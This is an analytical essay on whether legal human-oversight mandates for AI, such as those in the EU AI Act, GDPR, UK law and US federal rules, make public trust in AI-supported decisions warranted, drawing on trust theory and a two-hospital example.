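# Human oversight mandates and warranted public trust in AI-supported decisions

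## What would make public trust in an AI-supported decision warranted?

Human oversight mandates are legal rules under which a person must be able to monitor, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or must take part in its decisions. Governments have written such rules, notably in the European Union's AI Act, for systems that help decide who gets a benefit, a job, a loan, medical treatment or bail. The rules are meant to ensure that a person catches the system's mistakes. Lawmakers also expect them to make the public trust AI-supported decisions, meaning decisions about a person that draw on an AI system's output, whether or not a human formally makes them. But whether the public should trust these decisions depends on what the human overseer achieves and on the basis for people's trust.

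### Two hospitals

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, presents a thought experiment about which of two hospitals deserves more trust. Both are in the same town, are short of staff, and use a tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica lets DocBot set the plan. BetterTogether has doctors review each plan and change it where they see fit.

BetterTogether is the natural answer and may well be the correct one, but to be sure we would need to know how often DocBot is wrong, how often the doctors notice, and how often they change a plan that was right. In-Mind supposes that DocBot diagnoses correctly in 90 per cent of cases and that doctors working alone manage 80 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients, DocBot then gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If the reviewing doctors correct 40 of the wrong diagnoses but overrule 5 per cent of the right ones (these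 figures are invented), they make 45 new mistakes. BetterTogether then gets 895 patients right, compared with 900 at AutoMedica. If the doctors wrongly overrule only 2 per cent of the right diagnoses, 18 in all, BetterTogether gets 922 right, but a patient in the waiting room could not tell which of the two rates applied.

Besides accuracy, a patient may want the doctor to give her an explanation, a chance to argue, or somebody to hold responsible if things go badly. These hopes are reasonable, but each depends on a factual assumption that may be false. DocBot's output may be as opaque to the doctor as to the patient. The doctor may also have no authority to depart from it, in which case arguing with her is useless. In-Mind adds that a human with a purely symbolic role can still make the process feel familiar, much as a phone shows a picture of a credit card during a payment even though the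 picture plays no part in the transaction.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Psychologists mostly understand trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will act as one hopes. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) adapts this definition to machines. A person trusts an AI system when she perceives it as trustworthy for a particular purpose and accepts vulnerability to what it does. If she sees no risk, she is not trusting it. The paper illustrates the risk with credit scoring. A loan officer who uses the score fears that the borrower will default, while the applicant fears an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate, so the two are vulnerable to different errors in the same score.

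What a person trusts a system to do matters as much as the risk. Jacovi and Miller call this a "contract", meaning any specific behaviour the person expects the system to maintain, such as accuracy, equal treatment of different groups or protection of private data. The question "Do you trust DocBot?" is therefore incomplete. A patient could sensibly trust it to choose a drug but not trust it with her records. She could also trust BetterTogether's doctors to spot a dangerous dose while doubting that they would ever reverse a plan because she objected to it.

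Reliance is conduct, where trust is an attitude. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by delegating the computation of a prediction to it and accepting the result. People can rely without trusting. A patient with only one hospital within reach relies on DocBot whatever she thinks of it, and most people who apply for benefits or stand before a bail court are in her position. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, warn that attitude and conduct come apart in the other direction too, since people may profess trust in a system and then not use it. So figures on uptake are poor evidence about trust. (Some philosophers go further and hold that machines admit only of reliance, the sort one has on a chair. That dispute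 matters less where people are part of what the public has to trust.)

Trustworthiness is the competence, reliability and commitment that make a person, institution or system fit to be trusted with a given task. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences and found the word used sometimes for an objective attribute of the trusted party and sometimes for the trusting person's impression of it. Everett and colleagues call these actual and perceived trustworthiness and stress that either can exist without the other. Whether trust is warranted depends only on actual trustworthiness.

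The qualities that make trust warranted differ for people, institutions and AI systems. In the work that Mehrotra and colleagues survey, scholars look for competence, predictability, benevolence and integrity in people. In public institutions they also look for transparent and accountable procedures and for results that serve the general welfare. In AI systems they look for qualities such as robustness, safety and fairness. A treatment plan from BetterTogether involves a machine, a doctor and a hospital, so it can fall short on any of these criteria. For example, an accurate DocBot and a conscientious doctor do not help much if the hospital gives the doctor no time.

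### When trust is warranted, and when it is justified

People can trust a trustworthy system for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller account for this by defining trust as warranted when trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a prediction tool with a polished interface. A well-funded project can afford both a better model and a better interface, so a user who trusts the tool for its polish will often turn out to be right. But the polish does not improve the predictions. If the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, this user would trust the tool as much as before, while a user who trusted it for its performance would trust it less. The first user's trust was therefore unwarranted even while the tool worked.

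Jacovi and Miller propose an experiment based on the same idea. Researchers would measure how much people trust a system, change how well it actually performs (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and then measure their trust again. Under this proposal, the size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Induced trust comes from a signal that would have produced it whether or not there was anything trustworthy behind it. The signal, called a trust cue, is a visible feature from which people infer trustworthiness, such as the interface or the presence of a human.

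A doctor who signs off treatment plans can work as a trust cue, but she is a harder case than the interface because she might also correct a diagnosis. In the version of BetterTogether in which review helps, removing the doctors would presumably lower both the quality of the plans and the patients' trust, so that trust would appear warranted. If the doctors stayed but had only ten seconds per plan, quality would also fall, but trust would not fall with it if it came from the doctors' mere presence. This second experiment is more informative for an oversight mandate, since a hospital that wants to comply cheaply has every reason to keep the doctors visible and cut back on the review that nobody sees.

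A problem with using the definition this way is that Jacovi and Miller restrict it to trust in AI. They say it does not apply to trust between people or to trust in the developer behind a system. A person can be able and willing to keep a promise and still fail, for instance because she caught a cold, and then it is hard to say whether she was trustworthy. The restriction matters here because overseers are people. It seems less serious if the object of trust is the hospital's whole process for producing treatment plans. One doctor's cold is bad luck, but a hospital can measure the share of plans that go wrong over a year, and its managers can change that share. It makes sense to ask whether trust would change in response.

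In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi distinguish a physician's trust in an AI system from the public's trust in the "AI-user dyad", the system as a particular person uses it. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a usually more accurate AI about a picture of a skin lesion. She asks which parts of the image drove its prediction, finds that they lie far from the lesion, and goes with her own judgement. Her scrutiny makes the pair more reliable without changing the reliability of the AI itself. Because Ferrario and Loi understand trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, they reach the apparent paradox that, to trust AI, the public must be able to trust the people who use it not to trust it fully.

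Ferrario and Loi also think that warrant alone is not enough, and that trust should ideally be both justified and warranted. Trust is justified when the person has good reasons to believe the system is trustworthy, and warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes that belief. Trust can have either property without the other. They describe a physician who stops checking a tool's output because a new function lets him view summary statistics of its training data. They count his trust as warranted, but the statistics are not a good reason to stop checking. More generally, a causal link between trust and trustworthiness does not determine how much trust is appropriate.

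Ferrario and Loi mention the opposite case, justified trust without warrant, only in a footnote, and consider it of little practical interest. For oversight mandates, it may matter most. Suppose a resident of the town reads that the law obliges BetterTogether's doctors to review every plan, and that the review does work. She has a reasonable basis for trusting the hospital. But if the doctors had been signing without looking, the same law would have been in force and she would have read the same sentence. Ferrario and Loi come close to this point at the end of their paper. They allow that public trust might rest on valid proxies, such as a brand's reputation, and so be justified without being warranted, and they suggest that new institutions could then audit AI-user pairs.

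### Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust

Distrust can also be right or wrong. A person who distrusts another party believes it may act against her interests and declines to be vulnerable to it, so distrust is more than an absence of trust. People can trust or distrust a system that is trustworthy or untrustworthy, which gives four combinations. Most of the examples below come from *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a bioethics article on how patients and clinicians misjudge medical AI.

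A patient may trust a trustworthy system and take the drug it recommends because a medicines regulator approved the system on the basis of proper trials. She still faces the remaining risk of error, which her own good judgement cannot remove. The bioethics article distinguishes her from a patient who trusts the same system merely because it is convenient. The second patient gets the same good drug, but her habit is dangerous because it will lead her to trust the next convenient system as well.

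Trusting an untrustworthy system does the most direct harm. The article's example is Watson for Oncology, a cancer tool that suggested overly aggressive treatments. Such a system could seriously harm a patient who trusted it because of marketing, or one who stopped checking after finding that a single recommendation agreed with the guidelines.

A patient from an ethnic minority has good reason to distrust a diagnostic system if she knows that its developers trained it only on data from other populations. Her distrust delays her diagnosis or makes her find another route to one, but it is still worthwhile. More broadly, Jacovi and Miller point out that hardly any system will be trustworthy for every purpose, and that warranted distrust of an imperfect system's weak points allows people to use it at all.

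Distrust of a trustworthy system, the remaining combination, gets less attention because it leaves no obvious victim. Someone may go without an accurate diagnosis because she believes a conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive, or because the system once gave odd advice and she dismissed it entirely. The loss falls mainly on the person who distrusts the system, but widespread distrust can also harm society. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes distrust as corrosive because it undermines the cooperation that private and public action need.

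Everett and colleagues therefore insist that the goal is trust in proportion to trustworthiness, not more trust. A mandate could lead patients to trust BetterTogether when its review is only nominal, and to avoid AutoMedica when AutoMedica makes fewer mistakes.

### Who can see what

Five parties have a stake in a treatment plan at BetterTogether, and some see much more of it than others. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The town's other residents are the wider public, who may become patients and who vote on how hospitals are run. The doctor who reviews the plan is the overseer. The hospital, which uses the system, is the deployer, and the company that developed DocBot and put it on the market is the provider. The provider knows how DocBot performed in testing. The deployer knows, or could find out, how many plans its doctors change and how long they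 spend on each. The overseer sees the individual case. The patient sees a plan and perhaps a doctor, and the wider public sees neither.

Much research on trust in AI concerns people who knowingly use a particular system. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public trust needs a separate explanation. In their view, people distrust AI because no developed regulatory ecosystem yet guarantees that the AI systems around them are trustworthy. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles, a data scientist, said that members of the public cannot determine whether an individual AI is trustworthy, and that it is not their job. She said they need to know that somebody with the right skills is examining AI and has the authority to impose sanctions when it does harm or is likely to.

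This division of labour is persuasive, but much depends on what "need to know" means. A belief that competent examiners exist can be as unfounded as a belief that a doctor reads the plans. Jacovi and Miller accept that expert opinion can lead non-experts to trust a system, but add that this trust is only as good as the evaluation method behind it. That raises the further question of whether the examiner deserves trust. This may be easier to judge than whether the system does, because there are fewer examiners than systems and outsiders can check them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that audits can also let public officials and journalists verify companies' claims about their algorithms.

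Without such a channel, people fall back on cues. Everett and colleagues describe how people quickly judge the competence and morality of other humans from very little information, and do the same with AI. They also note that developers could misuse badges and certificates for "trustworthy" AI to create unwarranted trust. An announcement that a human oversees the system could be misused in the same way.

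### What the overseer does

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a research seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes the overseer's job as detecting malfunctions or violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory decisions, and intervening. The job has two basic forms. A human in the loop takes part in each decision, which cannot go ahead without her; BetterTogether's doctors are in the loop. A human on the loop watches a system that acts on its own and steps in when something looks wrong. BetterTogether's doctors would be on the loop if DocBot's plans took effect automatically while a doctor watched them on a screen and could halt them. In an Oxford podcast, the legal scholar Johann Laux (2026) described oversight in roughly this way, with humans who "look over the shoulder of the AI system", monitor its behaviour and intervene.

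In either position, an overseer can err in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when there is reason to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In the example of the two hospitals, doctors with automation bias leave the 100 wrong diagnoses uncorrected, and doctors with algorithm aversion overturn some of the 900 right ones. Telling doctors to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. Patients can also be averse to algorithms, and those who are will prefer BetterTogether regardless of how its doctors perform.

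### Three tests

Whether human oversight gives the public warranted trust in an AI-supported decision comes down to three questions.

1. Does oversight improve the decision or its correction?
2. Would trust fall if it did not?
3. Can the public get evidence of either?

The first question, about trustworthiness, is whether the doctors' review improves on DocBot alone. BetterTogether passes if the review leads to better outcomes for its patients, or if mistakes that reach a patient are noticed and corrected sooner. If it fails, the doctors' review gives nobody a reason to trust the hospital more than its competitor, though BetterTogether could still be a good hospital, since DocBot might be excellent.

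To test whether a town's trust in its hospital is warranted, suppose the doctors are still visibly in place but no longer review its AI-supported decisions carefully. If the town would trust the hospital just as much, the doctors' presence has induced the trust without warranting it. Trust can depend on trustworthiness to different degrees. Trust that collapses only after a scandal does respond to trustworthiness, but late, after patients have been harmed.

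The third question is about reasons, and so about justification, but it also bears on warrant. Few members of the public will ever watch a doctor review a plan, so their trust can follow the quality of the review only if somebody with access finds out and tells them. Evidence of that quality is hard to get. A regulator can use a checklist, which is simple but may not show whether oversight works, or run empirical tests in all the settings where humans oversee AI, which takes a lot of money and time. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) treat balancing the two as a key difficulty. Ferrario and Loi add that large sets of test data exist for algorithms but not for a given physician working with one. They doubt that patients would see such data even if somebody collected it, because a poor result would stigmatise both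 the physician and the hospital.

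## What do oversight laws require, and is public trust one of their aims?

The most detailed human oversight mandate is in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Langer and colleagues list education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas where such systems operate. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, so they do not apply yet. An older rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does apply, and the United Kingdom and the United States have newer rules of their own. These laws specify, in varying detail, what an overseer must know and be able to do, but they require much less in the way of evidence that oversight improves decisions.

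### Designing for oversight and staffing it

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

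Article 14 also lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". She must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, bring the system to a safe halt, and remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement is weaker than it looks, because an overseer can know about the bias and still accept a wrong output.

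At BetterTogether, these rules would require DocBot's maker to explain the tool's weaknesses to the doctors and give them a way to reject a plan. They would not determine whether a doctor has ten seconds or ten minutes for each plan. The hospital decides that, within the loose limits of *Article 26*. The European Commission's text of the article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could well include time, but the article sets no minimum and expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

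Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record what the overseer did with each output, a hospital could use them to calculate how often its doctors change a plan. Article 26 does not require anyone to calculate this or to find out which changes were right.

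The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule is stronger than the general one because it requires a check, not just the ability to make one. But it has two weaknesses. EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where someone may lose their liberty because of a false match. The Act's recital on the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

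A separate "AI literacy" duty used to support these oversight requirements by making providers and deployers ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and specifies that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters most for the many AI tools outside that category.

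### Bias, transparency and explanations

Human oversight is one of several safeguards in the Act. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. Detecting such bias often requires sensitive data. For example, a provider can hardly check whether DocBot misdiagnoses one ethnic group more often without knowing who belongs to it. The Omnibus therefore lets providers process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

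The Omnibus extends the permission to deployers, on the ground that their conduct can also produce biased results. Such conduct could include doctors overruling DocBot more readily for some patients than for others. But the Omnibus explicitly creates no duty for deployers to look for such bias.

Article 13, on transparency, mainly covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and it must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and the oversight measures it needs. A patient has no right to see these instructions. Under Article 26, the deployer must tell her that a high-risk system helps make decisions about her, but only if the use is listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The deployer does not have to tell her how well anyone oversees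 the system.

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives her more, including a right to an explanation. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not depend on full automation, so it also covers decisions that a human formally takes. To describe the system's role honestly, the deployer would presumably have to mention that the human nearly always follows its output.

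The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc describes the right as overshadowed by its GDPR equivalent, because it applies only to certain high-risk systems and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Article 86 right might not cover DocBot at all, because the Act treats many medical devices as high-risk under Annex I, as regulated products, and the right applies only to systems under Annex III.

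### The "solely automated" gap

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out the older GDPR rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

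The word "solely" lets an organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output and claiming that the employee makes the decision. The GDPR's specific duties to explain the logic of automated decisions then no longer apply either. AutoMedica would have to comply with all of these rules, while BetterTogether could avoid them by having a doctor sign everything. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by a London barristers' chambers, describes the "solely" qualification as a long-standing concern.

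European data protection authorities tried to close the gap in guidelines that they finalised in 2018. In their view, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The legal standard of meaningful human involvement, which requires the overseer to have real influence on a decision and not merely approve it, originated in these guidelines. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and they deal with a reviewer who does too little inside one organisation, whereas the case that reached the Court of Justice involved two organisations.

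A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal the factors it used or their weights. It also said that its customers, such as lenders, made the actual decisions.

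The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard her appeal, recognized that under this argument SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision, because it made none. The lender, which did make the decision, could not explain the score because it lacked the information. The court also noted that in practice the score normally determines whether and on what terms a lender will contract with somebody.

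In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The Court rejected SCHUFA's view that only the lender decides, as the National Law Review reported. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

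The ruling narrows the gap because it makes the output's influence decisive, whoever signs the decision. It is less certain how far this reasoning extends, because the judgment concerns a score that passes from one company to another, while most overseers work for the organisation that uses the system. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner drew the parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions. But the judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly", so a bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 can still argue that its staff give the score only moderate weight, and an applicant would find that hard to disprove.

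The law firm Arthur Cox notes that SCHUFA also left open how much an organisation has to explain when Article 22 applies. The CJEU addressed this question in a case from Austria, which its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found their credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court had already held that the agency failed to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, but it was still unclear what the agency had to disclose.

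The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since hardly anyone could understand it. It may be more useful to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. If the agency believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national law may not, as a rule, deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

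This is a substantial right for the individual. A customer who learns that an old address lowered her score can dispute the address. But she does not learn how often the agency is wrong about people like her or, if a human reviewed the score, whether the review was done well.

### Definitions of human involvement outside the EU

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the standard into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not qualify as meaningful involvement. The Act also relaxes the prohibition on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on a wider range of legal grounds, as long as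 they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. A British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to add a token human reviewer, because UK law restricts solely automated decisions less.

California's privacy regulator has the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its 2025 regulations on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business is exempt from them if the human involved knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the person doesn't meet all three conditions, the business must give consumers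 notice, information about the logic and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. One exception allows the business to offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of an opt-out.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people a route to human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. The memorandum comes closest to requiring evidence of performance, because tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes, but it does not require agencies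 to measure the overseer's contribution separately.

None of these definitions requires that human involvement improve decisions. In the example of the two hospitals, the doctors whose review left BetterTogether slightly worse than DocBot alone changed 85 plans out of 1,000, while those whose review helped changed 58. Judged by how often they depart from the machine, the first group is more meaningfully involved. These doctors also know how to read the output, consider other information and clearly have the authority to change plans. They would pass California's test, even though their patients would be better off with DocBot alone.

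The laws also differ on who has to prove that human involvement is real. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the principles of lawful and fair processing, so an organisation that relies on human review should be able to produce some evidence of that review. A record of changed decisions and a job description might be enough. These would be evidence that the overseer influences decisions, but evidence that she improves them would have to include the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that she corrects) and the wrongful override rate (the share of correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones). No provision discussed so far requires anyone to report either figure.

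A right to human intervention may exist so that a person can put her case to somebody, which she can value even if it doesn't improve her chances of a correct decision. It would therefore be unfair to treat the omission purely as a mistake by lawmakers. But if that is the right's purpose, an organisation cannot cite the right as evidence that its decisions are more accurate.

### What applies today

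The AI Act avoids the GDPR's gap when determining which systems are high-risk. According to Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. Oversight is instead a duty that applies to systems in that category. A related exemption covers systems that do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they only carry out a preparatory task. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

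The larger problem at present is timing. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Article 86 was not postponed and, on the general timetable, has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules were postponed too. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027.

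| Rule | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In application since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26, for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in Annex I products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally from 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect until the classification rules apply |
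| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, automated decisions | In force since February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21, minimum practices | Deadline for agencies passed in April 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

The EU mandate will cover less than the dates in the table suggest. A high-risk system that is on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same type and model. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring tool in 2029 and have no oversight duty under the Act, because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027. A resident who has read that the law requires human oversight of AI in credit decisions cannot see whether a given tool is exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

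The GDPR may change as well. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Omnibus came from a legislative package that also proposed GDPR amendments, which were still under negotiation.

Authorities are only now issuing guidance on what effective oversight means in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and separate guidelines on the requirements themselves are to follow. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 after missing a February deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

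A technical standard may turn out to matter more than either. If the EU adopts a standard as "harmonised", a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard, devotes its third part to human oversight. It distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously. It also has sections on overloaded overseers, situations where nobody could intervene in time, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other.

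The draft also has a section on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. If the final version makes providers measure how often overseers follow wrong outputs, it will require part of the evidence that the statutes leave out. DIN says the standard is aimed primarily at providers, so the evidence would still come from them and not from the hospital where overworked doctors use the tool. DIN set the public comment deadline at 7 October 2026, so the text may change.

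### Trust as an aim

Article 1 of the AI Act (reproduced with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lists several purposes, including to improve the EU's internal market, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Read literally, the article makes trustworthiness an aim but does not mention trust. However, the policy behind the law closely linked the two. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission called for an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and companies the legal certainty to develop it. M-25-21 goes further by including "Public Trust" in its full title.

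The word "trustworthy" came into the Act from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. The guidelines were voluntary and set seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
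7. accountability

The Act's recitals list all seven, and several became binding duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 covers oversight, Article 13 covers transparency, and Article 15 covers robustness. Article 10 covers data governance and part of non-discrimination. Societal and environmental well-being remained mostly voluntary. The experts meant the list to describe AI that deserves trust, and the legislature turned much of it into conditions for selling a product.

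Whether an oversight mandate succeeds depends on which half of "uptake of trustworthy AI" has priority. If the aim is uptake, inducing trust is enough, but if the aim is trustworthiness, a mandate succeeds only where oversight improves the system's use, even if nobody notices. Legislators presumably wanted both and assumed that trustworthiness would lead to uptake. That assumption is weakest for people who have no choice, since a benefits office can adopt a scoring tool even if no claimant trusts it.

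Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, object that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, prohibits the riskiest and allows high-risk systems onto the market once their providers have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Systems that meet this standard then count as trustworthy. But experts judge whether the risk is acceptable, and citizens' trust in the authority using a system depends on many other factors, as the three found when they reviewed research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector. They conclude that the EU has adopted a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling its regulation. In their view, it is uncertain whether the Act can engineer citizens' trust, and people's actual trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems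 in use.

A defender of the Act could accept the distinction and still think the approach sound. No system is free of risk, and a patient's trust in an approved medicine can be warranted even though it carries some. Legislators cannot order a company to be trustworthy in general, but they can require it to control particular risks and punish it if it does not. Acceptable risk would then be the part of trustworthiness that law can enforce, and citizens would decide whether to respond with trust. This seems the best reply, and it refutes the idea that a risk threshold is the wrong kind of thing to base trust on.

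The Act requires less independent checking than medicines regulation does, though. A medicines regulator examines trial results for a product that it neither tested nor sells. The Omnibus indicates that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, so providers of hiring or credit tools assess their own compliance. Their assessment may also rely on the overseer, since Article 14 assigns risks to human oversight, particularly those that remain after the other safeguards. If the share of errors that the overseer catches is unknown, so is the size of the remaining risk, and judging that risk acceptable is partly a guess.

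Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on whose judgement counts. A loan officer and an applicant could reasonably disagree about the error rate of the same credit score because they fear different errors. The provider makes the first judgement, and its customer is the lender.

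## Why might these requirements justify public trust?

Supporters of human oversight mandates can argue that people have good reason to trust AI-supported decisions when the law requires institutions to check them. Some philosophers would object that trusting an AI system is a category mistake, a bit like resenting a lift for breaking down, and that no law can make it reasonable.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

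The objection rests on a distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986. In her view, as summarised in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023), a reliable person keeps her commitments, whereas a trustworthy person keeps them out of goodwill towards whoever depends on her. That is why people can feel betrayed by those they trust but not by things they merely rely on. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If you trust someone to look after a precious vase and he carelessly breaks it, you may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, you may be upset, but demanding an apology from the shelf would be absurd.

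Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On every account of trust he considers, the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. A "rational" account requires only this and treats trust as a prediction. An "affective" account also requires goodwill, and a "normative" one requires the trusted party to recognise an obligation and be open to blame for breaking it. AI systems satisfy the rational account, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance. They fail the other two because they feel nothing for the people who depend on them and cannot bear responsibility. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* takes the same view of the AI systems that patients depend on.

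Ryan's concern is partly practical. If the public came to see AI systems as trustworthy in their own right, a carmaker whose self-driving car crashed could more easily blame the car. The EU's ethics guidelines call for the technology itself to be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations around it. Ryan would instead call good systems "reliable" and concentrate on making the organisations that use them trustworthy.

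### Trustworthy by function

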